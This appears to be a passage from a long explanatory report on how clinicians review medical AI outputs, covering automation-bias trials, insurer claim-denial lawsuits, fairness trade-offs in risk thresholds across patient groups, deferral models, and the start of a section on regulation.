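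Combining people with AI tended to beat either alone when the people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to reduce performance when the AI was better. People who are better at a task are probably also better at recognising which advice to reject. Most clinical review involves a decision, and combinations also reduced performance in tasks that required one, such as classifying an image. They did better in tasks that involved creating something, such as a text.

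Strong and colleagues seem to disagree, since most of the 140 studies they reviewed reported benefits for human-AI teams. But a study can report a benefit if a doctor does better with the tool than without it, even if the tool does better alone. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time alone and 80% with a tool that is right 90% of the time by itself, the tool has helped the doctor, but the team is still 10 points less accurate than the tool. Strong and colleagues also found that studies mostly measured short-term performance on a task and seldom followed what happened to patients. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and describe the results in this field as mixed.

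In trials, physicians who use a language model often do not clearly outperform the model alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some physicians access to GPT-4 and others only conventional resources. The typical score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. In a later trial of treatment decisions, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it, but they took longer and did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled such studies and found that clinicians with a language model did not always do better than the model alone.

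These comparisons put the reviewer at a disadvantage, though. In most of them, the doctor and the software read the same written case, which someone else has prepared after examining and talking to the patient. The doctor can't go back to the patient, and so loses the main advantage of a human reviewer. The results are strong evidence against having a doctor recheck a tool's reasoning from the same record, but much weaker evidence against review by someone who can examine the patient.

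### Where review worked better

In some studies, clinicians benefited from a tool and resisted many of its errors. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians working in dermatology to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and cites what it finds. They judged whether each cited source supported CORA's answer, and could then change their own.

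Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The advice corrected 110 wrong answers and led physicians to replace 23 correct answers with wrong ones. The researchers then separated the cases in which advice could make a difference:

| Physician's view of the citations | CORA right, physician first wrong: share who switched to the right answer | CORA wrong, physician first right: share who kept the right answer |
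|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 77% (93 of 121) | 35% (8 of 23) |
| None supports it | 34% (17 of 50) | 92% (23 of 25) |
| All cases | 64% (110 of 171) | 65% (31 of 48) |

Physicians almost always resisted CORA's wrong advice when they judged that no citation supported it, but followed it about two-thirds of the time when they thought one did. Checking the sources therefore worked as a safeguard only when physicians could see that the sources didn't support the answer. These findings rest on a small number of cases, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so those whom CORA had already persuaded may have read its sources more generously.

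CORA alone probably still did better than physicians using it. Its answers were right about 87.5% of the time (calculated from the published figures) on the 192 questions that three physicians each rated. Physicians with CORA's help reached 82.6%, but that figure covers all the questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

Wrong advice did little harm to pathologists' accuracy in a randomised crossover trial of PulmoFoundation, a model that reads lung tissue slides (*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, 2026). The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%). Pathologists became less accurate after seeing its output in 32 readings, and only 12 met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong suggestion. They were working in their own specialty and could check the model's suggestions against the tissue in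 front of them. The model's low error rate also meant that they saw few wrong suggestions.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. AI suggestions raised the accuracy of their leading diagnosis by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong suggestions hardly lowered it, but this is weak reassurance because the physicians had been right only 11.5% of the time without help and so had few correct answers to lose. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. In a separate, easier test, 623 members of the public were asked to distinguish melanoma from harmless moles. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21 points if a language model explained the AI's answer and by 15 points if they saw only the prediction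 and its confidence.

Review seems to work best when the reviewer is an expert in the task and can check the advice against something other than the tool's own explanation. Many hospitals instead give a tool to the staff who know least about a problem, because those staff need the most help. They may benefit most from the tool overall but still be the least able to notice when it is wrong.

### Review at a second per claim

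The physicians in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had an average of 12.5 minutes for each case. Health insurers process so many claims that review can be far quicker. In 2023 ProPublica reported on PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis"), a system that the US insurer Cigna used to reject claims as medically unnecessary. Cigna's doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents that ProPublica cited (InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*). A single doctor denied as many as 60,000 claims in a month, according to Courthouse News.

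Reviewing 60,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each takes 20 hours. At five minutes each, it would take 5,000 hours, a month's work for about 30 people. No doctor could read a patient's file in a second, so if the figures are right, the doctors were approving batches of denials and had no real chance to find a mistake in any of them.

Patients sued Cigna in 2023. In a *Joint Scheduling Report* (2025), they allege that Cigna promised that physicians would decide claims but denied them in batches without evaluating each one. Cigna has called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and says that the lawsuits rest on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*.

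Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023) reports that about 80% of the denials that customers appealed ended in their favour. A closer look often changed the result in these cases, but the 80% figure can't be applied to all denials, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

In March 2025 a federal judge in California dismissed some of the lawsuit's claims but let the case proceed (Bloomberg Government, *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead*, 2025). The judge ruled on whether the patients had a plausible legal claim, not whether their account was true. In August 2026 the two sides jointly asked for more time (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines*).

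A second lawsuit concerns whether staff were free to disagree with a tool. UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, owns naviHealth, whose software nH Predict estimates how much care a patient will need after leaving hospital. Families of patients in UnitedHealth's Medicare Advantage plans (private plans for older and disabled people) allege that it used the software to deny coverage and override physicians' decisions. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1% of the days the algorithm projected. If so, a reviewer could rarely have approved a 25-day stay when the projection was 20, whatever the patient's condition.

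UnitedHealth denies this. A spokesperson for Optum, its health services division, said that the tool gives families and providers guidance on what care a patient may need, that coverage decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the plan's terms, and that the lawsuit "has no merit" (Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*).

The court has not decided the case, but evidence may now come out. In March 2026 a federal magistrate judge in Minnesota granted, in whole or in part, six of the families' seven categories of document requests (Becker's, *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*). The documents include internal records on whether UnitedHealth designed the technology to override doctors' judgement (Albarazi, 2026, *UnitedHealth Must Reveal Nitty-Gritty In Claim Denial AI Case*). In May the court reset the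 deadlines for gathering evidence and for deciding whether the families can sue on behalf of all affected members (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August the parties were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

### Does review even out errors between patient groups?

A reviewer could in principle correct a tool that works badly for one patient group. But doctors' own error rates also differ between patient groups, and a tool can widen those differences even if it treats every group alike.

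Groh, Badri and colleagues (2024), in *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones*, showed physicians photographs of 46 skin diseases on light and dark skin. The participants, from 39 countries, included 389 dermatologists and 459 primary care physicians. Each physician listed up to three possible diagnoses, then saw a suggestion from an AI model and chose whether to add it to the list, make it the leading diagnosis or ignore it. The model was right 47% of the time, with very similar accuracy across skin tones. For the eight main diseases, the results were:

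| | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists: leading diagnosis correct | 27% | 36% |
| Primary care physicians: leading diagnosis correct | 13% | 22% |
| Dermatologists: correct diagnosis on the list | 37% | 60% |
| Primary care physicians: correct diagnosis on the list | 17% | 47% |

Primary care physicians' leading diagnosis was correct about 3 percentage points less often for dark skin than for light skin before they saw any AI suggestions. The suggestions widened that gap by 5 points. The researchers found no significant widening among dermatologists.

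The model was about equally accurate for all skin tones, so the wider gap must have come from how the physicians used it, and a fairness audit of the model alone would have missed it. Groh and colleagues suggest that generalists know less about what they can rule out on dark skin. Lyme disease, for example, typically causes a red or pink rash on light skin but can look brown, purple or off-white on darker skin. A generalist who doesn't know this has no good way to tell a right suggestion from a wrong one. Primary care physicians who said that most or all of their patients were white did particularly badly on dark skin, with a gap of 7 points before any help.

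Physicians gave up a correct leading diagnosis for a wrong suggestion in fewer than 2% of the readings in which the model was wrong. As in the study by Xu and colleagues, however, most of the physicians had no correct diagnosis to give up.

The effect on the gap seems to depend on how good the tool is. Xu and colleagues' model was right about 79% of the time, and they had trained it to perform similarly across skin tones. With its help, the gap among primary care physicians shrank from about 4.5 percentage points to under 3. Groh and colleagues also tested an artificially improved version of their model, which was right 84% of the time. Xu and colleagues report that this version also reduced the gap, and conclude that physicians may be more likely to accept a weaker tool's errors in cases they find difficult, such as diseases on dark skin. The changes are only a few points, and both experiments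 used single photographs, so the size of the effect in a clinic is unknown.

Review also did little to make selection more even across patient groups in the care-management programme that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where doctors considered only patients flagged by the score.

### What makes review more effective

Reviewers need enough time to look at each case, and a hospital can calculate how much its plan gives them. If a threshold produces 300 alerts a day and a proper check takes six minutes, the hospital needs 30 hours of clinician time each day. If it has only ten hours, it must raise the threshold, check only some of the alerts or accept that many reviews will be in name only. The experiments don't establish how many minutes are enough, but the Cigna figures show that review time can fall far below any plausible minimum.

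It probably helps if reviewers judge the case before they see the tool's answer. Xu and colleagues found that physicians who saw the AI's answer first were more likely to defer to it, especially when a language model explained it. When they saw the answer first with that explanation, the share who deferred completely was 19 percentage points higher. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), a study of hormone disorders, physicians rarely abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one, but they were more open to wrong suggestions that came early.

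The evidence on whether clinicians should judge a case before seeing the AI's output is mixed. Xu and colleagues found no difference in final accuracy between the two orders. A meta-analysis of 52 clinical studies found larger benefits when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged the case first, according to the abstract that Fitton quotes in *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*. One possible reason is that people are slower to give up an answer they have committed to, even when the tool is right. The same reluctance helps when the tool is wrong, so a first judgement is most valuable where the tool's errors are common or dangerous. It also records what the clinician would have done without the tool, which makes it possible to find out whether the tool helped.

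Warnings about particular answers can help too. In a second trial by Qazi and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three pieces of advice again contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), but the trial can't separate the effect of the rating from that of the benchmark figure. If all three models made the same mistake, a green light could also make the wrong answer look safer to reviewers.

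The layout of the screen affects how accurately physicians diagnose. Groh and colleagues randomly varied the order of the three buttons that physicians used to respond to a suggestion. When the button for changing the leading diagnosis was at the bottom instead of the top, dermatologists' leading diagnoses were correct 12 percentage points less often and primary care physicians' 7 points less often. Those losses are about as large as the gains from having the model. A hospital should test the exact screen its staff will use.

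Reviewers must be free to disagree with the tool. No experiment here tested what happens when they are not, but a reviewer who has to justify only overrides will learn to agree. A hospital can require a short reason for agreeing as well as for overriding, let overrides take effect without a manager's approval, and avoid targets for how often staff follow the tool.

Finally, an audit needs to establish whether reviewers were right, both when they overruled the tool and when they agreed with it. The override rate alone means little, because a reviewer who overrules 2% of outputs may be working with an excellent tool or may not be checking them. In the Nairobi trial by Agweyu and colleagues, for example, the expert panel's ratings imply that at least 150 of the 232 pieces of advice that clinicians set aside were sound. Some of that advice may still have been unnecessary for the patient, but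 a clinic with such figures would want to know why its staff ignored it.

A hospital can also measure how many errors reviewers catch by inserting a few known mistakes into practice cases, where no patient is at risk. The study by Groh and colleagues suggests that reviewers would benefit from seeing the results. Its participants learned the correct diagnosis after each image, and those given the more accurate of two models came to accept suggestions more often, even on images where both models suggested the same thing. The study also found that a fair model can widen the gap in diagnostic accuracy between skin tones, so the hospital should keep separate counts for each patient group of the errors that reviewers catch and the correct answers they overrule. The hospital also needs to check a sample of patients whom the tool did not flag.

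## Can the errors be made more even, and at what cost?

A hospital that finds uneven error rates can set different thresholds for different patient groups, retrain the model, add or remove an input such as race, or send more cases to clinicians. Each remedy equalizes something different, and most leave some patients worse off.

### Separate thresholds for each group

The most direct remedy is to give each group whatever threshold produces the same error rate. In the earlier example with perfectly calibrated scores, group A had 500 patients with a 5% risk and 500 with a 20% risk, while group B had 900 and 100. A single threshold of 10% caught 80% of the sick patients in group A and 31% of those in group B. The hospital could close that gap in several ways:

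| Policy | Sensitivity (A, B) | False-positive rate (A, B) | Whose care changes | Net loss, in found cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold of 10% | 80%, 31% | 46%, 9% | – | – |
| Raise group B's sensitivity | 80%, 80% | 46%, 74% | 640 patients in B with a 5% risk gain a flag | 36 |
| Lower group A's sensitivity | 31%, 31% | 18%, 9% | 308 patients in A with a 20% risk lose their flag | 34 |
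| Equalise both error rates | 43%, 43% | 24%, 24% | 232 patients in A with a 20% risk lose their flag and 157 in B with a 5% risk gain one | 35 |

In the last column, nine false alarms count as much as one found case, the weight that a 10% threshold implies. Because many patients share a score in this example, the hospital would have to choose at random which of them to flag. With finer scores, it would use a lower threshold for group B or a higher one for group A.

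Raising group B's sensitivity to match group A's finds 32 more sick patients but adds 608 false alarms, or 19 for each extra patient found. Healthy people in group B, who previously got far fewer false alarms than those in group A, then get far more. Lowering group A's sensitivity to match group B's misses about 62 more sick people. Equalising both error rates combines a smaller rise in group B's sensitivity with a smaller cut in group A's, and flagged patients then have a 20% risk in group A but only 11% in group B.

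Under all these policies, patients with the same risk get different care because of their group. If a hospital thinks finding the 45 missed patients in group B is worth 855 false alarms, it has a reason to lower the threshold to 5% for everyone, since flagging low-risk patients in group A would give the same ratio of patients found to false alarms.

Chohlas-Wood and colleagues give real figures for diabetes screening, which they assume is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. To miss the same share of diabetes cases in White and Asian patients (0.7%), a clinic would have to lower the threshold to 0.9% for White patients and raise it to 2.5% for Asian patients. Some White patients would then get a test that probably does them more harm than good, and some Asian patients would miss one that would probably help them. Screening the same share of each group causes similar problems. With a 1.5% threshold,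 the clinic would screen 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients. To screen the riskiest 85% of each group, it would need thresholds of about 2.5% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients.

Some people value equal treatment of groups for its own sake, whatever the effect on health. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues accept that this position is defensible but want its supporters to acknowledge that it can make health outcomes worse.

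Separate thresholds are easier to justify when they correct a fault in the scores. If a tool reports half the true risk for one group, a threshold of 5% for that group and 10% for everyone else gives the same care to patients with the same true risk. Recalibrating the scores would have the same effect.

### One threshold, with calibration checked in every group

Developers can also try to make a model more equal by penalising differences between groups during training. Pfohl and colleagues tested whether this improves decisions, using US insurance claims for people aged 40 to 75 with no history of cardiovascular disease. Their models predicted the ten-year risk of a heart attack, a stroke or fatal heart disease, which doctors consider when deciding whether to prescribe statins. They measured net benefit at risks of 7.5% and 20%, the thresholds for intermediate and high risk in US guidelines.

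Researchers compared ordinary training on all patients with alternatives that included training a separate model for each group, penalising unequal performance, and focusing on whichever group the model served worst. Ordinary training usually gave the highest AUROC for every group. A few alternatives slightly increased net benefit for some groups, but only because their scores were better calibrated. After the researchers adjusted the thresholds to correct for miscalibration, no alternative gave any group a higher net benefit than ordinary training.

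In another experiment, the model was penalised for differences in sensitivity and false-positive rates between groups. A strong penalty made the error rates nearly equal by pushing everyone's score towards the average. As a result, the model overestimated low risks and underestimated high ones, and net benefit fell in every group. Adjusting the thresholds recovered most of the loss but made the error rates unequal again. A very light penalty did little harm and improved calibration.

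Pfohl and colleagues therefore recommend that developers aim for a model that predicts well and is calibrated in each group, then choose the threshold by weighing the benefits and harms of treatment. Checking calibration is essential because even their ordinary model overestimated risk. Their study covers one prediction task, and they assume that outcome records are equally reliable for every group, which was not true of the cost data in the care-management programme.

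A single threshold also fails some patients, such as the 45 sick patients in group B who get no flag. Finding them without hundreds of false alarms would take better information, such as another test result. Getting that information costs money, but it doesn't require the hospital to withhold care from anyone else.

### When treatment helps some groups more than others

A common threshold assumes that treatment does as much good and as much harm in every group. If a drug prevented half as many deaths in one group but had the same side effects, a threshold of 10% for everyone else would correspond to about 18% for that group. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, propose a measure that allows for such differences. For a group of n people,

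subgroup net benefit = 1 − π + λ × [TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)]

Here π is the group's prevalence, TP and FP are its true and false positives, and t is the best threshold for that group. The treatment effect, λ, is 1 if treatment removes all the harm of the condition and 0 if it does nothing. Both t and λ can differ between groups. The part in square brackets is ordinary net benefit, which is zero for every group if nobody gets treatment. Adding 1 − π accounts for the worse starting point of a group with more disease.

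Suppose that treatment in the two-group example halves the harm. Per 1,000 people, the single threshold then raises group A's score from 875 to 903 and group B's from 935 to 941. By this measure, the tool narrows the gap between the groups because it gives more help to group A, which was sicker to begin with. Judged by sensitivity alone, the tool would seem unfair to group B.

Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues applied the measure to 477,558 people aged 40 to 70 in UK Biobank, a large research database. Their model predicts who will develop type 2 diabetes within five years, so that doctors can refer people with a risk above 15% to a programme on diet and exercise. A score of 10,000 would mean that nobody in the group had the disease:

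| Ethnic group | Nobody referred | Model that uses ethnicity | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 9,801 | 9,808 | 7 |
| Other | 9,679 | 9,690 | 11 |
| Black | 9,572 | 9,597 | 25 |
| Asian | 9,380 | 9,435 | 55 |

The model helped every group and narrowed the gap between White and Asian people by 48 points (95% confidence interval 32 to 66). Without ethnicity as an input, it underestimated risk in Asian people, and their gain fell by 32 points, more than half. Referring a random 5% of people would also have narrowed the gap, by 25 points, but it would have left both groups worse off. These figures assume that the programme prevents 58% of cases in every group, so the example doesn't test the measure's main advantage. A developer who wants to use the measure would need trial results for each group.

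If a hospital can treat everyone above the threshold, helping one group takes nothing from another, but when capacity is limited, it can. In a second example, the researchers modelled lung cancer screening for 480,488 people, where the best threshold would flag about 5% of them. With scans for only 3%, the programme could give the most deprived fifth of the population a lower threshold than everyone else. Across the best available policies, that fifth's score varied by 4.2 points per 10,000 people, compared with only 0.8 for the whole population. A programme could therefore do considerably more for the most deprived people with only a small loss to the population overall.

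People disagree about how much overall benefit to give up, which is a question of values. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues asked 144 US citizens how to divide a fixed budget for free rides to court between Black and White residents, when Black residents lived farther away and their rides cost more. Only 19% chose the division that got the most people to court, which was 730. The most common choice was an equal split, which got 710 there.

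### Should race be an input?

Adding race to the US diabetes model of Chohlas-Wood and colleagues corrected two errors. Without race, the model would have led nearly 14% of Asian patients to miss worthwhile tests and about 9% of White patients to have needless ones. For a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5, for example, it estimated a risk of 1.9% and recommended a test, although only 1.3% of such patients have diabetes.

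The benefit to each patient is modest, because most of these patients are close to the threshold. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people whose true risk is 2%. It finds 20 cases, and 980 people have a test they did not need. A threshold of 1.5% implies that finding one case is worth about 66 unnecessary tests, so the overall gain is equivalent to finding about five cases without any unnecessary tests. That is worth having across a whole population, but someone who strongly objects to using race might reasonably give it up.

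Using race could encourage a belief in inherent racial differences and deepen the distrust that many patients from minority groups already feel towards the health system. Another objection is that it is wrong in itself to base a decision about a person on a group they can't leave. Using race can also raise legal problems.

A more practical objection is that race often stands in for other factors. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, note that race may be linked to disease through income or living conditions, which differ between places and change over time. A correction that works in one city may therefore be wrong in another. A hospital that can measure the underlying cause has less need to use race.

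Adding race to a model can also make its predictions less fair if the records it learns from reflect unequal care. When developers added race to the model of emergency admissions, which learned from doctors' past decisions, the gap in sensitivity between White and Hispanic patients widened. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues describe a similar problem with models that predict cost as a substitute for need. Leaving out demographic traits and past spending can make such a model better at identifying need, because those inputs mostly reveal who has had access to care.

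The case for including race is therefore strongest when the model predicts an outcome that was measured the same way for everyone, as with the blood tests in the diabetes survey. A developer can train the model with and without race, then compare calibration and missed cases in each group before deciding whether to include it.

### A threshold that leaves no group with more missed cases

A hospital could instead require a tool to serve every patient group at least as well as the hospital's doctors already do. Iscoe, Li and colleagues (2026) chose a threshold this way in *Evaluating the Potential Impact of AI on Urinary Tract Infection Diagnosis*, as an analytical exercise rather than a recommendation for practice.

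Emergency doctors often have to decide whether to treat a suspected urinary tract infection before the urine culture results are back. The study covered 149,449 visits to nine emergency departments in one US health network between 2013 and 2021. All the patients were non-pregnant adults who had a urine culture and went home afterwards. The model estimated the probability of a positive culture from the rapid urine test and the site where staff performed it, without using age, sex, race or medical history. A language model then searched the doctor's notes for symptoms. A visit counted as an infection if the culture was positive and the notes mentioned at least one symptom, which was true of 13.4% of visits.

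The researchers divided patients by age, sex, race and ethnicity and compared the 19 groups with at least 2,000 visits. They lowered the threshold one percentage point at a time until the model missed a smaller share of infections than physicians in every group, which happened at 28%. They also considered two other thresholds. If the model's probabilities are calibrated, each implies a different weight for a missed infection:

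| Threshold | Where it comes from | False alarms equal to one missed infection |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | Youden's index | 5.7 |
| 28% | Fewer missed infections than physicians in every group | 2.6 |
| 42.3% | Risk at which half of primary care clinicians said they would treat | 1.4 |

As usual with Youden's index, the 15% threshold follows from the share of patients with a positive culture (15.1%) and does not account for the harm of either error. The 42.3% threshold reflects clinicians' judgement, but it would break the rule about missed infections. The highest whole-number threshold that satisfied the rule was 28%, so at 42.3% the model would miss at least as many infections as physicians in one or more groups.

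At 28%, the overall results were:

| | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Infections missed | 32% | 36.6% |
| Patients without an infection who received the diagnosis | 7.8% | 9.1% |

Across all the visits, the model missed about 900 fewer infections than physicians and made about 1,700 fewer false diagnoses. It also made fewer false diagnoses in each of the 19 groups. The reduction in false diagnoses is more informative than the reduction in missed infections, because the researchers had chosen the threshold to guarantee fewer missed infections.

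The comparison favours the model in some ways. Iscoe and colleagues inferred physicians' diagnoses from the records, counting either an explicit diagnosis or a suitable antibiotic with no other infection to explain it. A doctor who suspected an infection but waited for the culture would count as having missed it. The same search for symptoms helped define the correct answer and the model's answer, so the model could not get that part wrong. When the researchers ignored symptoms and used the culture alone, the model still made fewer errors of both kinds in every group, but its advantage in false diagnoses shrank.

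Results were better for every group but still unequal. For both the model and physicians, White non-Hispanic patients aged 85 or over had the most false diagnoses and the fewest missed infections. Men aged 18 to 44 had the fewest false diagnoses. This resembles the pattern by age in the sepsis scores and probably reflects, at least in part, how common infections are in each group.

To compare how evenly the model and physicians performed, the researchers calculated the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation across groups divided by the mean, for two measures. One was accuracy. The other was the *diagnostic odds ratio*, the odds that an infected patient receives the diagnosis divided by the odds that an uninfected patient does. A lower coefficient means more even performance, and the table gives 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

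| Variation across the 19 groups | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.039 (0–0.36) | 0.080 (0–0.40) |
| Diagnostic odds ratio | 0.48 (0.14–0.81) | 0.33 (0.004–0.66) |

The model seems more even by accuracy and physicians by the odds ratio, but the intervals overlap so much that neither difference is reliable. The two measures can disagree because small changes in a low error rate can change the odds ratio a lot. If a test detects 70% of infections, raising its specificity from 95% to 98% increases the odds ratio from 44 to 114. With 13% of patients infected, accuracy rises only from 92% to 94%. The ranking also changed with the threshold, so a developer who can choose the measure and threshold after seeing the results can make either the model or physicians look fairer.

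A rule that no group may do worse than before avoids the main harm of equalising error rates, which is that some patients lose care they need. But the standard is current practice, so if physicians missed half of one group's infections, a tool that missed 49% would pass. The threshold for everyone also has to suit the group in which physicians already do best relative to the model, which may mean more false alarms in all the other groups.

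### Hiding or deferring doubtful predictions

Some developers keep the threshold unchanged and limit the harm from the predictions most likely to be wrong. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, tested a second model, called an auditor, that predicts which of the first model's outputs are likely to be wrong or uncertain. Those outputs are hidden from the clinician, who decides alone.

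They used emergency department records from Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville and a hospital in Boston. At triage, the model predicted death or a transfer to intensive care. At discharge, it predicted whether the patient would return within 30 days. The clinicians' own decisions came from the records, but the researchers simulated how clinicians would respond to the model. They assumed that clinicians changed their minds only when the model predicted a worse outcome than they had. The simulated clinicians always did so for patients who were elderly, took many medicines, had at least five chronic conditions or had a severe complaint, and did so 20% of the time for everyone else. The AUROCs were:

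| Task | Clinicians alone | Model alone | Clinicians see every prediction | Auditor hides some (best version) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, Nashville | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Triage, Boston | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Discharge, Nashville | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Discharge, Boston | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.92 |

When clinicians were better than the model, the auditor prevented most of the harm from following it. When the model was better, hiding predictions removed useful help, and showing all of them worked best. A hospital therefore needs to know whether clinicians or the model are better at a task before it adds an auditor.

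Brown and colleagues measured fairness as the average gap in sensitivity and false-positive rate between groups defined by race, age and sex. Decisions were usually more even with the auditor than when clinicians saw every prediction. But where clinicians outperformed the model, their decisions without it were at least as even. An auditor could learn that a model works badly for one group and hide most of that group's predictions, so that only other patients benefit from the tool. That did not happen in this study, but a hospital should count hidden predictions separately for each group.

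The simulation also assumed that clinicians would decide as usual when a prediction was missing, but clinicians in the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues did not. The benefits of an auditor could therefore be smaller in practice, or disappear.

*People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human–AI Cooperation* (Zhang, Masroor and colleagues, 2026) makes fairness part of the deferral rule. Its system, PecMan, trains a separate model for each patient group. For each image, another model then selects one or more of these models, a clinician or both. Developers set how much of the work clinicians should do. PecMan requires each patient's group only during training, whereas earlier fair deferral methods required it when making a prediction.

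The researchers compared PecMan with eight other methods on skin images, mammograms and two collections of chest X-rays. They used a version of AUROC that falls when performance differs between patient groups, and averaged it over every possible division of work between clinicians and software. PecMan scored highest on all four collections, beating the next best method by 1.1 to 1.6 percentage points.

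Its clinicians were simulated too. They were right 98% of the time on skin images and 95% on chest X-rays, and their mistakes were random. Real clinicians make more mistakes on difficult cases and sometimes on particular groups. In the study by Groh and colleagues, for example, primary care physicians were less accurate on dark skin. A deferral rule designed as if clinicians were equally good with everyone may send patients to the reviewers least able to help them. Each collection also had only two groups, such as men and women, and every extra group would require another model to maintain and test.

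Deferral based on confidence alone can put a particular burden on small groups. O'Neill and Costello (2026), in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning*, argue that models have less evidence about minorities and so abstain on them most often. When they sorted people in US census data into sets with identical recorded traits, 37% of non-White people were in sets of 25 or fewer, compared with 9% of White people. The data are not medical, but a clinic could face the same problem. Patients from small groups would wait longer if clinicians are slower than the tool, but they might benefit if clinicians are more accurate. A hospital can check for both effects by comparing waiting times and missed cases for deferred patients in each group.

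### A fair model at a new hospital

A correction that works at one hospital may not work at another. Yang and colleagues trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from Boston, using ordinary training and five methods meant to make models fairer or more robust. They then tested the models on images from other US hospitals and from Spain and Vietnam.

The researchers first confirmed that networks trained only to detect disease also encode the patient's age, sex and race, even when race is not an input. Networks that encoded more of this information tended to have larger gaps in error rates between groups. With ordinary training, the share of enlarged hearts that a model missed differed by 20 percentage points between patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40. Some of the fairness methods closed that gap on Boston images with little loss of AUROC. In models that identified healthy X-rays, however,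 smaller gaps in error rates came with larger gaps in calibration, as the impossibility results predict.

The improvements did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues examined 16 combinations of a diagnosis and a demographic trait. In five of them, the models that were fairest in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more, fairness in Boston only weakly predicted fairness elsewhere. A model moved from Stanford to Boston also became less fair. At Stanford, it wrongly declared sick men and women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston, that error rate rose by 0.8 percentage points for men and 3.9 for women.

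A developer usually can't see the new hospital's data in advance, so the researchers looked for a way to choose a model using only the original images. On average, the models that encoded the least demographic information had smaller gaps at new sites than the models with the smallest gap in Boston. Of the training methods, one that removes such information worked best.

Later work has kept the warning but questioned that solution. *Toward Robust Medical Fairness* (2025) notes that most studies of bias in medical imaging still assume a model will be used on the same kind of data it was trained on. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) argues that removing demographic information can create new bias. In one of its experiments, the researchers deleted half of the chest X-rays of women with the disease, which made the disease appear more common in men. As in the diabetes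 example, removing every trace of a group can remove information about risk. The experiment did not involve a new hospital, so it does not overturn the result of Yang and colleagues.

*The Case for Local AI Development*, on software that checks former miners in southern Africa for tuberculosis and silicosis, proposes developing tools where people will use them. It argues that imported systems lose accuracy when patients, disease or equipment differ from the training data, and that marginalised groups usually suffer most. Some regions have too few labelled X-rays to train a good model, but testing an imported one on local patients and adjusting its threshold takes far fewer.

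## What does the law require?

European and US laws regulate medical AI before developers sell it, while hospitals and insurers use it, and after it has harmed someone. None of the laws below sets a maximum error rate, a maximum difference in error between patient groups, or a confidence level below which a tool must abstain. The EU AI Act, for example, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and a US rule on discrimination requires "reasonable efforts". Developers, hospitals and insurers have to choose the thresholds themselves.

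### Approval before sale

In the United States, most AI tools that count as medical devices need the FDA's authorisation before they go on sale. In 2016 Congress took some decision support out of the definition of a device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency reads that exemption. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
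2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as symptoms, test results or guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions or gives that professional recommendations.
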